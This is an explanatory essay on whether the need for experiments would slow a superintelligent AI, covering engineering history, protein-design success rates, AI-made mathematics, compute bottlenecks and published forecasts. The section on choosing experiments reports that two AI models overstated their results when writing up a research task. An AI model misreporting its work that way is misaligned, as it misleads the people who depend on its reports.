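Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that people overrate hands-on experience. Ruthenis treats a skill as a collection of rules of thumb about which actions tend to achieve a given goal in a given environment. On this view, someone who already knows how the environment works and what they want can calculate the rules, so practising would give them no further information.

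Ruthenis uses the example of noughts and crosses, where a person who has just learned the rules can see that the centre is a good opening move without playing a game. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of an edge on two. Counting lines is only a rough guide, however. A corner opening is harder to answer, because only one reply, the centre, avoids defeat against perfect play, while a centre opening has four safe replies. A person can also work this out without practice, though it takes a longer calculation.

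Engineers have to discover the rules of a real environment, and Ruthenis accepts that practice is often the most efficient way to do so. A critic replied that outside mathematics and computer science, people know quantities only to limited precision, so every designer needs some contact with reality. The critic also pointed out that Ruthenis had not named one major technology that engineers built without trial and error.

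Ruthenis answered that engineers could learn everything they need from small experiments, many of them unrelated to rockets, and then build a rocket that works the first time. They build prototypes because that is usually far cheaper. Ruthenis also argued that if nobody can know a quantity precisely enough to design a device, nobody can build the device by trial and error either. That is wrong for anything adjustable. A violinist, for example, can tune a string by turning a peg until the note is right, without knowing the string's tension.

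The rocket example is stronger, but even there somebody has to run experiments, though not necessarily on the finished machine. The Wright brothers came fairly close to working this way. When their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced too little lift, they tested up to 200 small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel, and their next glider flew well. Their powered aircraft flew in December 1903, three days after a failed attempt had damaged it. But by then they had also made hundreds of glides while learning to steer.

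### Sokolsky's thirty years

In *Contra EY* (2022), Nikita Sokolsky disagrees with Yudkowsky, arguing from history that people can build things quickly once they know how but take decades to develop new technologies. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its Covid-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both projects built on decades of earlier work. For technologies that started with much less, Sokolsky counts 27 years from the Wrights' first efforts to mass-produced aircraft, 63 from an early submarine to one that could sink a warship, and 36 from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced vaccine. Sokolsky concludes that even a very intelligent AI would need at least 30 years to develop something comparably new.

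The aircraft figure is too high, because factories were already building thousands of aircraft during the First World War. One reader of Sokolsky's post objected that few people worked on submarines for much of those 63 years, and that other inventions had to wait for better materials. The periods also include years spent finding money and customers. These periods are therefore poor evidence of how many trials a new technology needs.

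Sokolsky's argument about tools is better. Even a highly automated factory makes only a particular set of products, and people have to alter the machinery before it can make others. A system with a perfect design for a new device might first have to design the machines that make it and the machines that make those, any of which could fail.

### Five stages in a row

titotal has criticised the nanotechnology scenario, in which each machine builds a more advanced one, on these grounds. If the designer cannot predict how one stage will behave, the plan fails there, however good the other predictions are. titotal thinks it more than 99% likely that at least one stage of Yudkowsky's version is beyond practical calculation.

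If each of n stages works with probability p, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them work is

pⁿ.

If five stages each have a 90% chance of working, and the stages are independent, all five will work 59% of the time. At 50% each, the chance is only 3%. But the stages may not be independent. If the predictions for all five rest on the same theory of chemistry, they may be right or wrong together, and the chance that all five stages work could be as high as 90% in the first example.

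Readers who disagreed with Sokolsky suggested ways to make a chain safer, such as leaving a margin. Suppose the energy needed to break a bond between two carbon atoms varies by up to 5%, depending on what surrounds them. A machine that applies 10% more than the usual energy will break the bond without anyone calculating the exact figure. The extra energy must not break a neighbouring bond as well. A designer can also choose parts whose behaviour is easy to predict. Another reader doubted that enough such parts exist, since chemists often need experiments to learn how even fairly simple molecules react.

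Fallbacks help if the designer's predictions are already good. Suppose a project has five stages, and each can be completed in a way that is 90% likely to work. Adding a second, independent way that is equally likely to work raises the chance of completing all five stages from 59% to 95%. If each way has only a 50% chance of working, the chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 24%.

Checking each stage makes a much larger difference. Suppose a process has five stages, each of which works half the time, and the designer can tell immediately whether a stage has worked. Each stage then takes two attempts on average, or about ten in total. A designer who could test only the final product would need about 32 attempts at the whole process, which means completing 160 stages. Checking is itself a form of trial and error, but it requires far fewer trials, and a machine that checked its own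 work might finish them quickly.

titotal accepts part of this reply, since mistakes at one of the later stages would be cheap and the system could simply try again. The early stages are harder to judge because nobody has built a working example. Molecular manufacturing means making things by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions, and its best-known version would build with diamond-like materials. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, called the obstacles that one critic had raised "research challenges, not showstoppers". They may be right, but a problem that researchers can eventually solve may still take many experiments. In 2023 titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* described the field as "fairly dead", though a reader knew of at least two companies still working on it.

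### The two bombs of 1945

The uranium bomb may be the best answer to the critic who asked Ruthenis for an example. Nobody had exploded a bomb of that design before the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, killing tens of thousands of people. Physicists had tested a plutonium bomb of a different design in New Mexico three weeks earlier.

The uranium bomb used a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, much like the abandoned plutonium design. Engineers understood guns, and enriched uranium splits spontaneously so rarely that the pieces had time to come together. Physicists had measured how the material behaved close to a chain reaction and had test-fired the gun with ordinary uranium. There was also barely enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so a full test would have delayed its use.

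The plutonium bomb had to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides with explosives, a new and much less predictable process. Before the test, the physicists bet on how powerful the explosion would be. Their guesses ranged from zero to about twice the actual figure.

The uranium bomb was a major technology that worked the first time anyone used it, but only after years of experiments on its parts. The design was also very wasteful, since less than 2% of the uranium split. The designers could accept that waste, but an efficient bomb would have left less room for error and given them more reason to test it.

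### Space probes and satellite clocks

Space probes sometimes have to use new technology without a full rehearsal. NASA could not test the whole landing of its Curiosity rover beforehand, because no place on Earth has both the gravity and the thin air of Mars. Engineers tested the parachute in a wind tunnel and flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet. In August 2012 a hovering platform lowered the rover to the ground on cables, and the full sequence worked on the first attempt.

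The European probe Huygens, which left Earth in 1997 aboard the Cassini spacecraft, bound for Saturn's moon Titan, had more trouble. In 2000 engineers sent Cassini a test signal that imitated the probe's and found that the receiver would lose much of the data. The receiver's designers had not allowed properly for the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when the sender and receiver move relative to each other, which physicists had understood for more than a century. Engineers could no longer reach the receiver, so they changed Cassini's path to reduce the relative speed. When Huygens landed in 2005, it transmitted on two channels, but Cassini recorded only one because somebody had left out the command to switch on the other receiver. About half the pictures were lost, but much of the other data survived because Huygens had sent it on both channels.

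Huygens succeeded because its engineers had a spare channel and several years to find and correct a mistake. Engineers have no such chance with a device that has to work within minutes of being switched on.

The switchable correction for relativity on the 1977 navigation satellite was an even cheaper precaution. Einstein's theory predicted that the orbiting clock would gain 446.5 parts in a trillion, and engineers measured a gain of 442.5. An uncorrected clock would gain about 38 millionths of a second per day. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that fraction of a second, so ignoring the effect would soon have ruined the system's accuracy. Ground stations for the later GPS satellites also compare the orbiting clocks with clocks on Earth and send up corrections, which remove errors whatever their cause, including causes nobody anticipated.

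### How often designed proteins work

Protein design, the first stage of the nanotechnology scenario, now gives the best measure of first-try success. Most of the evidence concerns binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as an antibody attaches to a virus. Before the recent AI methods, success rates were generally below 1%, or even 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Researchers made huge numbers of designs and improved the few that worked.

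*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (2025) compiled results for 3,766 designs. Of the 3,532 designs in a subset covering 13 targets, 391 (11%) bound. Newer systems have mostly done better. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) introduced Chai-2, an AI model that designs antibodies and their smaller relatives, nanobodies. Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025) described a competing system, and *Precision at Every Scale* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested a third.

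In one of the most recent tests, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two of Anthropic's general AI models a list of targets and a long set of instructions. Without human input into any design decision, the models chose where on each target the designed proteins should bind, ran open-source design software and ranked 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs.

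| Source | Type of protein | Targets | Designs tested | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* | Antibodies and nanobodies | 52 | About 20 per target | 16% |
| Nabla Bio | Nanobodies | 16 | 45 per target | 39% |
| Nabla Bio | Full antibodies | 16 | 45 per target | 18% |
| Cha and colleagues | Full antibodies | 8 sites on 6 proteins | 400 | 10.5% or 31.5% |
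| Shanehsazzadeh | Small proteins | 15 | 1,320 | 27% |

Cha and colleagues report two figures because they used a strict and a loose definition of binding. Definitions and targets also differ between studies, so *Agent-guided de novo design of nanobody binders against a novel cancer target* warns against comparing rates directly. Still, the improvement over the older methods is far too large for these differences to explain.

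Some systems need very few attempts. *BoltzGen* (2025) reports strong binders for six of nine unfamiliar targets, from 15 or fewer designs per target. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports success rates of 10% to 100%.

In Shanehsazzadeh's test, 49% of the designs that the models ranked first for a target bound to it. If each stage of a five-stage plan had the same chance of working, the whole plan would work about 3% of the time. Making several designs for each target improved the odds, but by less than it would have if the designs had succeeded independently. Among the top five designs in each ranking, 44% bound. With independent successes, at least one of the five would have bound about 94% of the time, but at least one did so in only 27 of 41 rankings, or 66%.

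Designs for the same target tended to succeed or fail together. For one human receptor, 72 of 90 designs bound, while none of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein did. The software's confidence scores did little to predict which targets would fail. The three worst targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 for two much more successful ones.

A single oversight can make every backup design fail. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed short pieces of DNA to bind thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting. All 167 designs in the first round failed because the part meant to bind thrombin stuck to the extra DNA at the ends of the molecule. Making more designs of the same kind would not have helped. The agents got 26% to bind in the second round and 42% in the third. Better reasoning might have caught the problem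 beforehand, since the rules for how DNA strands pair are well known.

### After a protein binds

A protein that binds its target still has to be usable. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* examined 614 proteins from 11 studies that had designed them only to have a particular shape. In laboratory tests, 269 were soluble, stayed as single molecules and had the right kind of structure. Most of the others either did not dissolve or clumped together.

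Chow, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, tested designed binders in living cells. They wanted to use the binders in CAR T cells, immune cells that doctors give an extra receptor so that the cells attack cancer. The team screened 1,758 designs for three targets, then put 17 promising binders for the first target into immune cells. Nine produced only a weak response, three activated the cells even when no target was present, and five worked much as intended.

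For the second target, CD19, more than ten designs attached to the purified protein, but none activated the immune cells by more than ten percentage points. On a cell, another protein, CD81, covers the place where the designs attach. The designs began to work when the team reduced the amount of CD81. Researchers had already published the structure of the two proteins together, so a more careful designer could have predicted this failure without an experiment.

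A binder for the third target, CD22, also activated immune cells against cancer cells that had no CD22. Chow and colleagues made 23 variants and tested them in cells. The best one kept its response to CD22 and cut the false response from 42% to 19%. The team also ran a computer search of known human cell-surface proteins to find out what else the original was binding to, but found no credible candidate.

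Other effects appear only in a whole body. For example, the immune system may attack an unfamiliar protein. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports finding binders for 9 of 18 targets by testing 4 to 24 designs per target, and little immune reaction in laboratory tests on samples from human donors. Such tests can rule out some bad candidates early, but they do not show how a patient will respond to months of treatment. Chow and colleagues found that an improved version of one of their first binders controlled tumours in mice at a low dose of cells, where receptors based on two approved treatments failed. They found this version by making and testing 21 variants of a design that already worked.

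## Research whose experiments run on computers

The designers of the cancer receptors had to make each variant and test it in living cells. A programmer who wants to know how quickly a program sorts a million names can run it, and because the test uses the program itself, there is no sim-to-real gap. Mathematicians can often do without even that test, because they want to know what follows from a set of assumptions. A simulation reveals only what follows from its assumptions, which is a serious limit when studying a liver but not when doing mathematics.

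If slow physical tests hold back other sciences, AI systems should do unusually well in mathematics. In 2026 they did.

### Mathematics in 2026

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. An early version of the company's Astra model found all ten solutions using about $2,000 of computing. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, as Quanta Magazine reported. This resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

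A singularity is a point where some quantity, such as the fluid's speed, grows without limit. The proof is about the equations, not water, which is made of molecules and never moves infinitely fast. To learn what water does under such extreme conditions, physicists still have to measure it.

In October OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says most results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

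The model made progress on about one problem in eleven, which is no better than the share of designed proteins that bound their targets in the 2025 compilation. But a failed proof uses only computing time. If each attempt took three hours, running 4,000 of them one after another would take more than 16 months. No attempt depended on another, so with enough computers they could all have run in one afternoon.

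Mistakes are also quick to correct, because finding an error in a proof takes careful reading but no new measurements. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It implies that a standard formula for the number of primes below x is never off by much more than √x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000.

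The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about an infinite list of numbers, the zeros of Riemann's zeta function. By 2004 Xavier Gourdon had used computers to check the first ten trillion, and all of them fitted the hypothesis. These checks were a kind of experiment, but no amount of checking could prove the hypothesis for the whole list. That required a general argument, which mathematicians did not have.

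Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the main steps from 6 October, when OpenAI announced one of the ideas behind the proof, to 16 November. Forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

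1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo that covered all 175,187 files and found no errors. This result took a day, while a new drug can spend ten years in trials.

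The first check deals with the closest thing in mathematics to a sim-to-real gap, a formal statement that does not match what people intended. Closing that gap takes expert reading, and experts had vetted this statement before the proof existed because it was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. A Lean proof can also differ from the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper showing that the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof do not correspond. The computer's check therefore supports the theorem but not the written argument.

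In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. This matters more for judging Claude's capability than for the experimental bottleneck, since neither Alpöge nor Claude had to wait for a physical test.

People now have to wait to understand the proof. Torres notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge did not publish them. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but it relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. A shorter Lean proof appeared on 25 November. A superintelligent system would presumably have less trouble following its own work.

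Computing power may have mattered even here. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) suspects that Alpöge succeeded partly because of his skill with AI and partly because he had access to better models and more computing power.

### Why experiments in AI research cost more

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. If he is right, each generation of AI could help make the next one better at research.

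An experiment in AI research usually means training a model with one thing changed and measuring whether it does better. This requires no laboratory work, but it occupies expensive chips, and a company has a limited number of them. More chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because training adjusts the model in many small steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one.

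Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether a shortage of chips would stop AI systems from improving their own software faster and faster. A sceptic says that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and that beyond some point adding researchers doesn't help without adding chips. One reply is that progress could still stay very fast once researchers were making the best use of their chips. The sceptic answers that good ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments and progress slows.

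Economists have a formula for cases like this, called the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here K is computing power, L is research effort and Y is the pace of progress, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing matters compared with research effort. The number ρ describes how easily either can replace the other.

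With equal weights and ρ = −1, the formula describes a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. Instant thinking removes the first half and doubles the pace. When ρ is between −1 and 0, extra thinking can make up for more of the missing computing, but only up to a limit, which disappears at ρ = 0.

Suppose ρ is −0.2, the weights are equal and computing power stays at 1. Then

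Y = (0.5 + 0.5L^(−0.2))^(−5).

As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. Unlimited researchers would make progress 32 times as fast as today and no faster. Most of the gain also takes an enormous increase in effort:

| Research effort | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 316 |
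| Unlimited | 32 | Unlimited |

With equal weights the limit is 2^(−1/ρ), which is very sensitive to ρ. The research group Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. At −0.1 the limit is 1,024. The limit also depends heavily on α, though Forethought treats it as less important than ρ. If ρ is −0.2, reducing the weight on computing from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the limit from 32 to more than 400, while increasing the weight to 0.7 lowers the limit to 6. Nobody has measured ρ or α for AI research, so the figure of 32 illustrates how such a limit works and is not a forecast.

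### Whether the limit would bind

Forethought doubts that estimates from other industries apply. Those estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by a factor of about two, whereas automated research might multiply research labor (L) by thousands or millions. The limit is therefore uncertain, and it could as easily be lower than the estimates imply as higher.

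Other arguments favour a higher limit. Economists' estimates are based on changes in the number of workers, not their quality. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if a company's whole research staff were replaced with people as good as its best. Their median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that, given time, people invent ways of working that suit whatever they have most of. Factories may take decades to reorganise, but very fast thinkers might reorganise their work in weeks.

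Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments, and that chips matter only for running them. If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run 200 of the same kind on the same chips. The sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are the large ones. If each experiment uses 1% of a laboratory's computing power, the laboratory can run only 100 at a time, however efficient its software becomes.

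Forethought answers that small experiments may show what large ones would find. It adds that algorithms have kept improving even though researchers have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, which have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing. But Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites two analysts who attribute much of the gain in intelligence per unit of computing to better data. If they are right, we can infer less from this record about how far better algorithms can go on a fixed stock of chips.

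Forethought also finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could stop failing experiments early, design better ones and improve every part of the software. A sceptic could still accept a low limit on the speed-up, as Forethought acknowledges. The sceptic would then have to explain why so many possible improvements add up to so little.

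Forethought mentions an extreme case in which unlimited AI researchers do the arithmetic of an experiment "in their heads" and need no computing for it, but concedes that this is impractical. An AI's thinking also runs on chips, so a system that thinks harder leaves fewer chips for experiments unless its own software becomes more efficient.

Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and so that the limit would matter little at first. But in the table, a thousandfold increase in effort gives a pace of 10 at one end of that range and 32 at the other, which suggests the limit would matter fairly soon. Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%. It defines a software explosion as a gain within a year, on existing hardware, equal to having 100,000 times as much computing power for training.

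### How well current systems choose experiments

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

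People had found a much better method, so the models lacked either good ideas or the judgement to choose which ones to test. A better reasoner would therefore have a lot of room to make progress with the same chips. But a single task with two models is weak evidence about AI research in general, and it does not show where the limit would be for a reasoner that chose well which ideas to test.

The overstated results also show why AI research is harder to automate than mathematics. A Lean checker rejects a proof with a gap, however confidently someone describes it. But a higher score after a training run may come from a better method, luck or a test that rewards the wrong thing, and telling these apart takes judgement and more computing.

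Evidence from inside Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

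A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two accounts don't quite contradict each other. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help, and a steady rate could hide a large contribution. But the October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

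### Skill that may not leave the data centre

Reed argues that even an enormous speed-up in AI research would not quickly produce a system that was good at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. AI systems that improved themselves inside a data centre would have only test scores to guide them, so he expects them to become very good at the tests but not necessarily at other things.

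Reed thinks that neither people nor machines get good at most things without practice. Programming is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself, and the Internet is full of programs. For most other jobs, the Internet has only descriptions and advice. His example is Dominion, a board game that Claude can write about persuasively but does not play very well. He says that learning more from each example would not solve the problem, because many tasks have no examples to learn from.

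Reed does not expect simulation to fill the gap either, because a system that has never done a job cannot tell whether its simulation of the job is right. Automatic graders can mislead even in programming. He reports that on SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept.

Reed adds a more speculative argument, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some facts do not exist until somebody acts. A company learns what people will pay for a new product by offering it to them, and before that there may be no settled answer for a simulation to find. Reed still expects superintelligence to arrive, but through years of costly use in real businesses, some of which AI companies might have to build themselves.

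Reed considers the best reply, which is that a system would only have to become extremely good at learning before it left the data centre, rather than master every job. It could then pick up each job quickly from a little real experience. He answers that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

Mathematics, programming, unfamiliar games and artificial worlds with hidden laws offer many kinds of problems, and a computer can check many of the answers exactly. Abilities can also carry over to tasks that did not shape them. People learn calculus and fly aircraft, although evolution never tested their ancestors on either. OpenAI's robot hand learned to handle a real block by practising in many simulators, none of which matched the real world. But all of those simulators contained a hand and a block. Nobody has shown that practice on invented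 problems prepares a system to negotiate a treaty or run a restaurant.

Even a superb learner would need some feedback from the job itself. Suppose it takes three months to find out whether customers come back to a new restaurant. An ordinary owner who needed six attempts would take a year and a half, while a system that needed only two would take six months. The system could learn far more from each round by opening fifty restaurants at once, but the round would still take three months.

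## Estimates of how fast a capable system could learn

In the restaurant example, nearly all the time goes on waiting for customers. Most research projects mix waiting with thinking. Suppose a fraction f of a project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and the rest is thinking. If thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast. However large s gets, the speed-up never exceeds 1/f. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967.

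In a ten-year drug project in which f is 40%, the researchers would spend four years waiting for cells, animals and patients, and six years thinking. If they could think ten times as fast, they would finish in 4.6 years. If they could think instantly, they would still need four years, so the project can go at most 2.5 times as fast.

The limit changes if better thinking also reduces the waiting. Suppose the four years consist of sixteen three-month rounds of experiments. An instant thinker who chose experiments well enough to need only eight rounds would finish in two years, five times as fast as the original project. If the same thinker also found a test that took one month instead of three, the project would take eight months, fifteen times as fast as the original.

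The fraction f also varies widely between projects. In the protein project that GPT-5 directed, the six incubations took about five days out of six months, so f was under 3%. In a long study of ageing, it might be over 90%. Published estimates of how fast AI could advance science differ mainly in how much of the waiting is assumed to be fixed.

### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei considers what would happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and give people instructions over the Internet.

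Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when land or machinery is scarce. Amodei asks the same about extra intelligence, and lists five things that could limit its value:

| Limit | Amodei's example | How it might loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Learning from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists cannot choose between their theories | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
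| Complexity | The chemistry of human metabolism is hard to untangle | Tools that measure or change one part of it precisely |
| People | Laws on clinical trials | Better trials, or less need for them |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

He expects these limits to hold a powerful AI back heavily at first, and less as it finds ways around them.

His estimate for biology rests on his view that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year. These discoveries are usually new tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long searches. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once. He guesses that powerful AI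 could make them at least ten times as often, giving 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

Amodei also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. He says that biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of bacteria's immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The history supports him only in part. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA in 1987, but they did not show that it protected bacteria until 2007, when they exposed bacteria to viruses in experiments. Gene editing followed five years later. But the first strong clue to CRISPR's immune role came from comparing DNA sequences that other people had already published. A better reasoner with the same databases might have saved several years, though not 25.

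### A fixed delay

Amodei says he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, even though a thousand years in ten is the same average pace. He explains that experiments and hardware involve a constant delay, because researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times. If the delay were three years and work otherwise went 200 times as fast as today, a hundred years of progress would take three and a half years, and a thousand would take eight.

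Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, doubling the research doubles the waiting. Which model is right depends on serial depth, the length of the longest chain of discoveries that each depend on the one before. If the extra discoveries are independent, laboratories can make them at the same time and the delay hardly grows. But over a thousand years of research, many discoveries would build on earlier ones, so the delay would probably exceed three years.

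Clinical trials are the longest waits in medicine, and Amodei blames much of their length on weak drugs. Testing a drug that barely works takes a very large study. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about

16/d²

patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the usual variation between patients. A drug with d = 0.1 needs 1,600 patients per group, while one with d = 0.5 needs only 64. Smaller trials can recruit faster, but doctors still have to follow each patient for long enough to see the effect. Amodei thinks a very good drug could get through the whole process in about a year, and that a few attempts at that pace would fit into his decade.

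He would also like reliable early signs of ageing, to speed up tests of anti-ageing drugs. In a footnote to his prediction that human lifespan might double, he concedes that people might achieve this within the decade without yet knowing it.

### Whether Amodei sets the limit too low

Some readers thought the estimate was too cautious. They objected that he gives no reason for AI to stop improving soon after it overtakes the best people, and that systems far more capable than the ones he describes could be running well before the end of the decade. They argued that such systems could put more thought into a single obstacle than humanity has put into any subject, and saw no reason to be confident that these systems would fail to speed up an experiment or avoid it. One critic suggested that capable robots alone might make experiments ten times as fast.

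Amodei had partly answered this objection in another footnote. He expects powerful AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine because the other limits will matter more. His position is consistent, but it assumes what the critics dispute. Their objection is a good reason to put more weight on speeds above his estimate. However, it doesn't provide a faster estimate, because none of them explained how to shorten a trial's follow-up period. Amodei also writes in a footnote that the pace he predicts is probably near the limit of what society could absorb without extreme turbulence, so his estimate may partly reflect how fast he thinks people should go.

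Amodei's later statements keep to a similar timescale. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports his September prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. Claude had just found a molecular machine that might be a new kind of gene editor, the sort of discovery his argument depends on. Turning such a discovery into medicine can be slow. Researchers published the CRISPR editing method in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. In its main trial, doctors had to see whether patients with sickle cell disease went at least a year without a severe attack of pain.

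*Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in a November video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the timeline in his 2024 essay began only when powerful AI arrived, and that the goals differed by disease. In the essay, he expected some rare cancers to survive and damage from existing Alzheimer's to be hard to reverse. The November claim is stronger but includes no further argument about how long experiments take, so the essay is still the better guide to his reasoning.

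### A formula for technological progress

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate the pace of technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They use what economists call an idea production function:

growth rate of A = αS^λ A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, measured by how much an economy produces with the same labour and equipment. S is research effort, and α is a constant. The model sets λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as much effort makes progress only about 32 times as fast, mainly because researchers duplicate each other's work. It sets β at 2.4 to represent ideas getting harder to find, so each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces growth less than a fifth as fast.

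If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its average over the last century, the formula gives technological growth of 1.25% a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times that rate. To reach it at once, effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. Effort then has to keep growing, because each year uses up ten ordinary years' worth of ideas. Over an ordinary century, growth of 4% a year multiplies effort by about 50, so the total increase by the end of the decade would be 21.5 × 50, or about 1,100. MacAskill and Moorhouse give 620 because they let effort grow by 40% a year for ten years, which multiplies it by 29 instead of 50.

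They expect AI to provide far more than either figure. Their conservative scenario begins when AI systems together match the world's human researchers. Each year after that, the software becomes 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power available to run it doubles, so research effort grows fivefold, or about ten million times in a decade. (One passage gives ten billion, but the paper's table and calculation use ten million.) They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress. Treating growth as continuous gives about 280.

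### Replacing equipment with thought

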